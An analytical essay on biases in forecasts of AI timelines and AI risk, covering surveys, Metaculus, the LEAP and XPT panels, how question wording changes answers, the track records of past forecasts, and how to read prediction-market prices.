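Early surveys of AI timelines drew heavily on enthusiasts. One of the best known, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had 170 respondents. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of them came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which reviews the early surveys, notes that the AGI groups gave the shortest timelines.

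*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that people who are hopeful about AI for reasons unrelated to expertise are more likely to enter the field, and that the most hopeful go into AGI research. In a collection of public predictions, AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did, who gave earlier dates than people outside the field. AGI researchers also made a large share of the predictions. AI Impacts concluded that the combined forecasts were probably too early by "roughly decades", but acknowledged that expertise could also explain the differences.

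That estimate now looks much too confident. The broader population of AI researchers has moved toward the enthusiasts' view. In surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences, the date for even odds of human-level AI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Todd found that AI progress has also been faster than both AI experts and superforecasters expected. So at least part of the gap that AI Impacts attributed to selection was probably an error by the other researchers. People who choose to work on a technology may be too hopeful about it, but they may also have noticed something their colleagues missed, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap.

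Grace and colleagues took more care over who answered. They contacted everyone they could find who had published at six leading venues, described the survey only vaguely in the invitation, and offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Still, only 15% replied. If the other 85% would have given dates 20 years later on average, the average for everyone contacted would be 17 years later than the respondents' average. They looked for signs of such a difference and found none large enough to change the results much, which is reassuring, although they couldn't observe the opinions of people who never replied.

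The mix of respondents affects the result of even a well-designed survey. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. A survey with more of them would give an earlier date, even if nobody had changed their mind.

A group's composition may matter more for forecasts of AI risk than for forecasts of timelines. Samotsvety is a small forecasting group whose members mostly have excellent records. In late 2022, its co-founder Eli Lifland published forecasts from 11 members in *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*. Some members had joined through social connections, which tilted the group toward effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a major danger. Lifland therefore calculated a separate figure for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining.

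| Question | All 11 forecasters | The five not previously engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |

The risk figures fall by about two-fifths, while the timeline figures change much less and in different directions. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers before averaging, so each number in the right-hand column averages only three forecasts. The difference also doesn't show which group is biased, since people may join the movement because they have studied AI risk and found it worrying. Samotsvety (2023) warned that members who thought AI important might have been keener to contribute to its next set of timelines.

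### How a forecast moves when nobody changes their mind

The Metaculus date for AGI can move without any forecaster changing their mind, although journalists usually report a move as a change of opinion. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80% on a five-day question and never changes it. Bailey forecasts 60% on the first day and withdraws after the third. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The community forecast starts at 70%, drops to 60% when Cedar joins, and drops to 50% when Bailey withdraws, though none of the three has changed their opinion.

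Newcomers have an especially large effect on Metaculus because its recency weighting gives the latest 44 of 1,900 forecasters about 40% of the weight. If every forecast counted equally, 44 newcomers who all gave earlier dates than everyone else would move the median to the 49th percentile of the others' forecasts. With Metaculus' weights, they would move it to about the 17th. If the latest 59 forecasters agree on a date, that date is the community forecast, because they have half the weight.

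Something like this may have happened in spring 2022, when several impressive AI results came out. The median forecast for general AI moved about six years earlier, to 2036, while the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month. The 70 newcomers were 20% of the total, but under Metaculus' current formula they would have had about seven-eighths of the weight if they had all forecast more recently than everyone else. Existing forecasters were presumably updating too, so the newcomers' actual share of the weight was smaller, but we can't tell from the median alone how much of the change came from them.

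There are good reasons to favor recent forecasts. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) explain in *Kairosis* that news arrives in bursts, and forecasts made before an important event may no longer be relevant. Their method starts by discounting forecasts gradually as they age, and discounts them much more sharply if opinion seems to have shifted since. For each past moment, it estimates the probability that the forecasts made before and after that moment follow different patterns. Each forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the latest shift.

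On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, the method detected a probable shift in early August 2017. It gave forecasts made after the shift weights of 0.8 to 1, and earlier ones less than 0.25. Across 650 Metaculus questions, the method was more accurate than standard ways of discounting old forecasts.

But neither this method nor Metaculus' formula can distinguish people who have learned something from newcomers who already believed it. Hassoun and colleagues' data didn't identify individual forecasters, so an influx of excited new users would look the same as existing users responding to evidence.

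Metaculus also lets people "reaffirm" a forecast by entering the same number again to show that they still believe it. This makes the forecast recent again, which solves the problem of stale forecasts for people who do it, but it can also move the community median toward an opinion that someone has held for years.

Researchers can separate changes of mind from changes in a panel's membership by comparing the same people's answers over time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel twice, nine months apart, to rate on a ten-level scale how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Those increases are better evidence of changing opinion than any movement in the Metaculus date, because new members can't have caused them.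 Metaculus could publish a similar comparison, since it knows who made each forecast.

### The case against Metaculus on AI

Lifland gave little weight to Metaculus' forecasts about AI, mainly because the site rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions. Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of the site's AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Joe Carlsmith's long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The other reason was that anyone can sign up and forecast, so the aggregate doesn't come from a select group of high performers.

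The complaint about incentives is still partly valid. Metaculus later introduced two rankings for accuracy. One averages a forecaster's scores relative to other forecasters, which suits people who study a few questions closely. The other adds up scores relative to chance, so it rewards answering many questions. On this second ranking, a person who earns 5 points on each of 200 questions gets 1,000, while one who earns 30 points on each of 20 questions gets 600.

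Hurried forecasts distort a median mainly when people all rely on the same headline or on the number already displayed. If Lifland's guess is right, careful forecasters make up about a fifth of participants, which is too few to fix a shared mistake. They can't move the median beyond the 37.5th or 62.5th percentile of the others' forecasts.

Forecasters elsewhere also take shortcuts. In the comments on Lifland's post, one superforecaster agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, and said they have no incentive to investigate every question deeply. LEAP may do somewhat better, because it asks panelists to explain their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute collected 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three surveys, though the word count doesn't show how much research went into each forecast.

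The objection to open membership is weaker. Until November 2024, Metaculus also produced a forecast that gave more weight to people with better records. On questions settled in 2021, this weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast. Giving skilled people more influence therefore made little difference on the site's questions overall, though it might matter more on questions that require a lot of reading.

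One commenter asked why Samotsvety's 25% was ten times higher than a Metaculus estimate of 2% to 2.5%. The questions weren't identical, and the gap may also exist partly because forecasters wouldn't lose points for wrongly dismissing the end of the world. But Samotsvety members' estimates of the chance of AI takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and Lifland warned readers not to overestimate the precision of the group's numbers. Neither figure can be checked against an outcome. Metaculus has analyzed how its AI-related forecasts performed, but that analysis can't include catastrophes that might happen by 2100.

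### Copying the number on the screen

A forecaster in a hurry can copy the community forecast. Metaculus staff conceded to a critic that anyone who always did this would score high on the ranking that adds up points, because the community forecast is generally good.

People who copy the median don't move it, but they make it harder to correct. Suppose 100 people make independent forecasts, spread evenly from 2030 to 2070, and 50 more copy the median of 2050. Then 20 well-informed people join and give dates before 2030. If every forecast counts equally, the median stays at 2050, whereas it would have moved to 2046 without the copiers. It won't move until more than 50 informed people have joined. The site would also have reported 150 forecasters before the informed people joined, although only 100 of them had contributed any information.

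When a poll gives recent forecasts more weight, copying can also prolong the effect of a burst of enthusiasm. If excited newcomers move the crowd's date from 2035 to 2031, people who copy 2031 the next week add new forecasts that help keep it there.

Metaculus hides the community forecast for a while after a question opens to discourage forecasters from copying it. It doesn't hide the forecast permanently because it wants to give the public useful forecasts as well as reward accuracy. This compromise works reasonably well for a question that lasts three months, but it does little to prevent copying on the main AGI question, whose median has been public for years.

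### Nearly the same question, 69 years apart

Even if every participant is careful and independent, the wording of a question can push all their answers in the same direction. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

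Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to who answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found the same pattern in the 2016 survey, where respondents put full automation of occupations 122 years away, so the gap isn't a fluke either. One possible explanation is that the occupation question came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people of obstacles. Another is that only the task question told respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the technology, although both questions told them not to.

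A smaller change also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the probability by certain fixed years. For the task question, the first version gave a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away, and the second gave a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The widely quoted date of 2047 therefore depends partly on that decision.

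Wording can affect estimates of risk even more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events and their odds.

If an exchange listed contracts on both tasks and occupations at such different prices, a trader could buy the cheaper contract and sell the more expensive one. No one can do this with a survey, and adding respondents would only measure the inconsistency more precisely. Lifland takes the gap as evidence that AI researchers haven't thought hard about the subject and that their forecasts deserve little weight. That seems too harsh on their knowledge of AI, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a single date from such a survey as what experts believe.

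### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had a subtler wording problem. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the report originally gave 23% as the average expert's probability for the rapid scenario. But the question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

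*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows that an expert's best-scoring answer can differ from the expert's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. The institute scores answers by squared error, so 36% is the best answer. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

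We can also run the calculation backward. If all the experts held those views of the panel and answered the question correctly, an average answer of 23% would mean that they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If they expected the panel to be unanimous and right, the same answer would mean they gave it a 23% chance. Many probably gave their own probability of rapid progress without accounting for the panel. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, which was three and a half pages long.

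The institute corrected the report, which now presents 23% as a predicted share of panelists. It defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas a panel vote can be counted and used to score forecasters. It also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. Titotal agreed that both points were fair but also wanted a direct question about probability, even if nobody could score it. Adding one would be a clear improvement, because someone who trusts the panel and someone who thinks its members will answer at random can predict the same vote.

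A commenter on the post separately objected that the "slow" scenario was itself ambitious. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030. Respondents had no slower option, so the labels may have led them to treat considerable progress as the minimum. Measuring how much this affected their answers would require running the survey with different scenarios.

### Why Metaculus' dates can seem to conflict

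Subtracting one median date from another can make Metaculus' AI forecasts look contradictory when they aren't. At one point, the median dates for "weakly general" and general AI were about 57 months apart, yet on a separate question about the time between weak AGI and superintelligent AI, the median was only 26 months.

But the difference between two medians doesn't have to equal the median of the individual differences, even if the same people answer every question and each of them is consistent.

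| Forecaster | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2036 | 8 years |
| C | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |
| **Median** | **2028** | **2035** | **1 year** |

The two median dates are seven years apart, but the median of the forecasters' individual gaps is one year. The earlier median date comes from forecaster B, who expects an eight-year gap, and the later one comes from forecaster C, who expects a one-year gap.

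On Metaculus, different people also answer each question, define the milestones differently and update at different times. Any of these differences could add a real inconsistency, but readers can't tell from the published medians how much of the discrepancy is real. Anyone who wants to know the time between the two milestones should use a forecast of that gap, provided the question defines both milestones in the same way.

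## Which way AI forecasts have been wrong

Forecasters expected too little progress on most of the questions about AI progress that have settled since 2022. People who distrust crowd forecasts about AI often assume the opposite error, with enthusiasts making the dates too early and the risks too high. Enough questions have settled to test the part of that assumption about progress.

### The 2022 tournament

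The strongest evidence comes from the XPT, whose participants gave their final answers a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of its 172 questions that have known outcomes. On four measures of AI progress, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened.

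| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

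The four outcomes are some evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters did, but not a lot. Any one of them favors the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and rapid progress in language models led to all four, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four separate ones. If they were unrelated, we could multiply the figures in each column. The probability of the whole set would then be about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which would favor the experts by 65 to 1.

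The Olympiad result is also harder to interpret, because the institute asked for the year in which AI would win gold, and only a success could have settled that question by 2025. The benchmark questions don't have this problem, because they would have settled whatever the scores were.

Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists may therefore tend to expect too much of the technology they work on, but AI progressed so fast that even the experts' forecasts were too low.

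Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat a rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Combining forecasts did not stop either group from underestimating AI, as expected when forecasters share the same error.

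### Metaculus' older questions

Forecasts on older Metaculus AI questions seem to have erred slightly in the other direction. An early outside review covered 41 settled questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the outcomes independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of a count that low. But advances in AI tend to happen together, which makes the low count less surprising, and the reviewer considered the evidence weak.

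Questions about when an event would happen need the same care as the Olympiad question. Of the 41 such questions, seven had settled by the time of the review, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. To account for events that were due but hadn't happened, the reviewer also looked at the 11 questions where forecasters had given at least a 25% chance that the event would have happened by then. Their forecasts implied that about seven of those 11 events would have happened, but only four had.

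On 16 questions about quantities, the forecasters were too confident but did not clearly lean in either direction. Half of the results showed faster or riskier progress than they had predicted, and half showed slower or less risky progress. However, 14 results fell outside the range to which the forecasters had given a 50% chance, compared with the eight or so expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

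In 2023, Metaculus responded to a critic who had called its yes-or-no AI forecasts "near chance". On 64 such questions, its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, while answering 50% every time would have scored a worse 0.25. In a simulation, even perfectly calibrated forecasts did worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because the outcomes of many of the questions were uncertain. On 88 questions about quantities and dates, the community also clearly beat a forecast that treats every possible answer as equally likely.

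A good Brier score is good evidence that forecasters aren't just guessing, but it doesn't show whether their forecasts are too high or too low. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². For an event with a 40% chance, forecasts of 30% and 50% both have an expected score of 0.25. A site could therefore get the same expected score whether it overestimated AI on every question or underestimated it by the same amount.

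### What enthusiasts predicted for 2025

In a newer survey, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its followers to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals with short timelines. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If enthusiasts exaggerate progress, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

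| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result | Actual change as a share of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
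| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

Respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue and greatly overestimated public concern. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, since the three companies' actual rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

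Forecasters also underestimated AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of these risks in its own models from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Forecasters had expected the increases in OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, giving them probabilities of 60% and 65%.

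People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the coming year about as accurately as those who expected them later. One reason, Epoch AI points out, is that some people have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters, not because they expect low scores.

### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

LEAP's panel made cautious forecasts for 2026 even though fast AI progress was already well known. Between April 20 and May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures for software tasks. An 80% time horizon of two hours means a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

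On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's forecast was already too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were only 18 and 24 minutes higher than the reported horizon, respectively, with more than seven months left in the forecast period. Since a record can't fall, those two forecasts could be too high by at most those amounts, but they could easily be much too low.

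The size of the panel's underestimate depends on how fast the horizon kept growing. Two members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If it grew at that pace from the Mythos result, it would reach 10 to 12 hours by the end of December, about three times the panel's forecasts. This may be too high, because Mythos may have been an unusually large jump.

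Superforecasters were no longer more skeptical than experts on this question. They expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030 and the public in 2037.

### A date that stayed two years away

Metaculus' forecast date for "weakly general" AI somewhat supports the complaint about enthusiasts. The question has been open since 2020, so we can compare each forecast with the time that has since passed. Three of the readings below come from the question page, listed under its author's name, Anthony. Another comes from Longterm Wiki, which stores copies of Metaculus' listings.

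| Date of reading | Median date | Time remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | The Decoder |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | 20 years | The Decoder |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 30 months | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 24 months | Anthony |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 22 months | Anthony |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | Anthony |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | 24 months | Longterm Wiki |
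| July 2026 | September 2027 | 14 months | Metaculus |

The median was once as early as October 18, 2025, according to the description of a Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* That date and the January 2026 date have passed. If the July 2026 forecast is right, the crowd's forecast was about 22 years too late in 2020, 15 years too late in 2022, and one to two years too early in 2023.

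When a forecast date keeps moving later, some of that movement is automatic, so it isn't proof of hype. In December 2024, forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive before September 10, 2025. It didn't, which eliminated that quarter of their probability and moved the median to the 62.5th percentile of the old distribution (25 plus half of the remaining 75). That point lies between the old median, December 2026, and the old upper quartile, October 2029. If probability was spread evenly between those two dates, the new median was about May 2028.

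The actual median in late October 2025 was October 2027, so it had slipped by much less than the passage of time alone would imply. Forecasters must have taken some of the year's news as a sign of faster progress, or newcomers with earlier dates must have joined. A headline that the crowd had pushed AGI back by ten months would have been accurate, but it would have suggested that forecasters saw signs of slower progress.

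### Forecasters who moved later, then earlier

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, have an unusually long public record of forecasts. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

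| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

The moves to later dates in 2025 were part of a wider shift in opinion. The first reasoning models made short timelines popular early that year, but opinion moved back toward longer ones in the second half (Wiblin, 2026). AI progress had also been slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that it had been about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. They had expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but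 it reached only 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded their forecast of $18 billion.

The largest revision followed METR's estimate in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually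 everything before 2028.

This is the best single example of enthusiasts underestimating AI, but it depends on an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up in overall progress between 1.3 and 3 times, and the low end of that range would justify a much smaller revision. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other forecasters who changed their dates after the same report, and many skeptics who did not. If METR's estimate is wrong, everyone who relied on it will share the error.

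### Bold predictions that failed

Famous predictions about AI have a worse record than surveys. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of them. Five had been settled by September 2026, and four of those had failed. The failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and that by 2025 it would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents, and be smarter than any human. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true, though superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance.

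The ledger's editors choose the predictions that attracted the most attention, and moderate ones rarely attract much. Timing also makes the enthusiasts look worse. A prediction that AI will do something by 2025 can be proved wrong in 2025, while a prediction that it won't happen before 2040 can't be proved right until 2040, though it can be proved wrong sooner. To count fairly, the editors would need to include cautious predictions from the same period and check whether the events predicted to be far off had already happened.

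The failures do suggest that people overestimate how quickly AI will change particular jobs, and perhaps how quickly it will gain physical skills. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI experts' forecasts with the years in which AI reached various milestones. AI wrote simple sorting programs in 2021, five years earlier than the experts had expected. They had also expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about mid-2021, but it still couldn't when the comparison was published. Applying the same correction to every AI forecast would therefore make some of them worse.

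### Why a good record on capabilities says little about catastrophe

The XPT's organizers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust, but so far it hasn't. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. More questions settle in 2030. One of them, again about capabilities rather than risk, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

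The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence about which forecasts of AI risk are right. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the annual risk at 1% and a skeptic puts it at 0.01%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96.1% under the first forecast and 99.96% under the second, so four such years favor the skeptic by only 1.04 to 1.

In a small survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement disappeared, which suggests that evidence about AI capabilities could settle much of it.

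The groups also forecast four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a halving of the world's energy use in a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates on the assumption that AI progress became three or ten times as fast, but this didn't close the gap. There were too few participants for the exact figures to mean much, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

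The probability of an AI catastrophe is roughly the chance that very advanced AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose a skeptic puts the first chance at 20% and the second at 0.5%, for a total of 0.1%. If benchmark results convinced the skeptic that advanced AI was certain to arrive, the total would rise only to 0.5%. Someone equally certain of its arrival who put the second chance at 30% would still have a total 60 times as high. Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are therefore a good reason to move their dates earlier, but a much weaker reason to multiply their risk estimates by a large factor.

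### Interest, knowledge and money go together

The people most interested in AI often know the most about it, and many also earn a living from it. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap*. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

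Anthropic's staff may expect more from AI because they know more about it. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three-quarters, compared with 26% of other US adults. Staff also see research that outsiders don't. But people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply for jobs there, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to hope they are right. The survey can't separate these explanations, because the same people have the knowledge, the enthusiasm and the shares.

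The gap extends beyond one company. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, also found that experts and the public differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions. A stake in Anthropic can't explain that result, though many AI experts have some stake in the field.

People who know the subject and take its dangers seriously, but don't work for the company making the forecast, offer a useful comparison. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance. The outcome will be known within months. If the prediction fails, that will count against the insiders, but a single failure can't show whether their mistake came from financial incentives, enthusiasm or honest misjudgment.

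Lifland's record shows the risk of simply discounting enthusiasts' forecasts. In 2021, when Lifland's median was 2060, Lifland generally assumed that people interested in AI and its safety were biased toward short timelines or selected for having them. A year later, Lifland wrote that "I (and the crowd) badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU" and moved the median to 2050, and by April 2025 it was 2031.

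## What an aggregator can correct afterward

Lifland's early discount for enthusiasm was a guess, and it went in the wrong direction. Journalists, analysts and forecasting sites often have more information, such as prices, interest rates, past errors and sometimes every individual forecast, and they can use it to adjust a market's or panel's forecast afterward. Most of the available methods depend on conditions that forecasts of AGI only partly meet.

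### Reading a price as a range

When a contract takes years to settle, opportunity cost leaves a range of wrong prices that nobody has reason to correct. The same reasoning works in reverse. Given a price, we can calculate which probabilities informed traders might hold without wanting to trade. As before, *q* is the price of YES and *G* is what a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to by settlement. Traders who care only about expected profit will leave the price alone if their probability *p* satisfies

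1 − (1 − *q*)*G* ≤ *p* ≤ *qG*.

Above the upper limit they would buy YES, and below the lower limit they would buy NO.

Suppose YES costs 12 cents, settlement is four years away, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The price then shows only that informed traders put the chance below 14.6%. The lower limit is below zero, so they may think the event is impossible. If the exchange pays 4% interest on open positions, the range narrows to 8.6%–12.5%.

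| Price of YES | Informed traders' probability, no interest | Informed traders' probability, 4% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5¢ | 0% to 6% | 1% to 5% |
| 12¢ | 0% to 15% | 9% to 12% |
| 30¢ | 15% to 36% | 27% to 31% |
| 50¢ | 39% to 61% | 48% to 52% |
| 70¢ | 64% to 85% | 69% to 73% |

*All rows assume four years to settlement and a 5% return elsewhere.*

If enthusiasts are holding the price up, informed traders' probability is probably near the lower limit of the range, so the midpoint is not a best guess. The calculation also assumes that informed traders have enough money to act and think the profit is worth their time. In a market with $1,500 of open interest, they may think 12 cents is far too high and still not bother to bet against it.

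The time to settlement and the interest rate are usually public, but an outsider has to guess what traders could earn elsewhere. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) estimates this from Polymarket prices. It takes contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days and calculates the yearly return to a buyer who was certain of being paid. Among the highest-priced contracts, the average implied return ranged from 3.1% to 6.9% a year, depending on the minimum price used to select them.

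They then divided each price by the present value of a dollar paid at settlement. Before this adjustment, contracts priced at 90 cents or more paid out more often than their prices implied, and the gap widened by 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days before settlement. The adjustment removed between 48% and 88% of that widening, so much of the apparent excess doubt about distant, nearly certain events is a discount for having to wait to be paid.

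The 88% figure is the least reliable because it comes from the highest of the estimated returns, and any real doubt about the outcome inflates those estimates. Gebele and Matthes also left out contracts whose prices later reversed sharply. This excludes some outcomes that looked certain but didn't happen, so the remaining contracts may look safer than they were at the time.

Raising a contract's price to account for the time until settlement doesn't work for cheap contracts. At a return of 4.4% a year, a 12-cent YES contract four years from settlement becomes 14%. But the matching NO contract at 88 cents becomes 104%, which has to be capped at 100%, implying that YES has no chance. The two answers conflict because YES and NO together cost $1 today, but a dollar paid in four years is worth less than $1 today. Someone who uses this method on an unlikely event should apply it to the NO price.

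The correction should also be smaller for some events with several competing outcomes, such as which company will announce AGI first. In many of these events, Polymarket lets traders exchange NO contracts on several outcomes for cash plus YES contracts on the rest. If traders want a 4% return for a year's wait and hold NO on seven nearly impossible outcomes out of eight, those seven contracts should cost an average of 99.5 cents by Gebele and Matthes' formula. A separate NO contract on an equally unlikely event should cost 96.2 cents. A price of 96 cents for a linked NO contract may therefore mean that traders see a real chance of that outcome, even though the wait alone could explain the same price for a separate contract.

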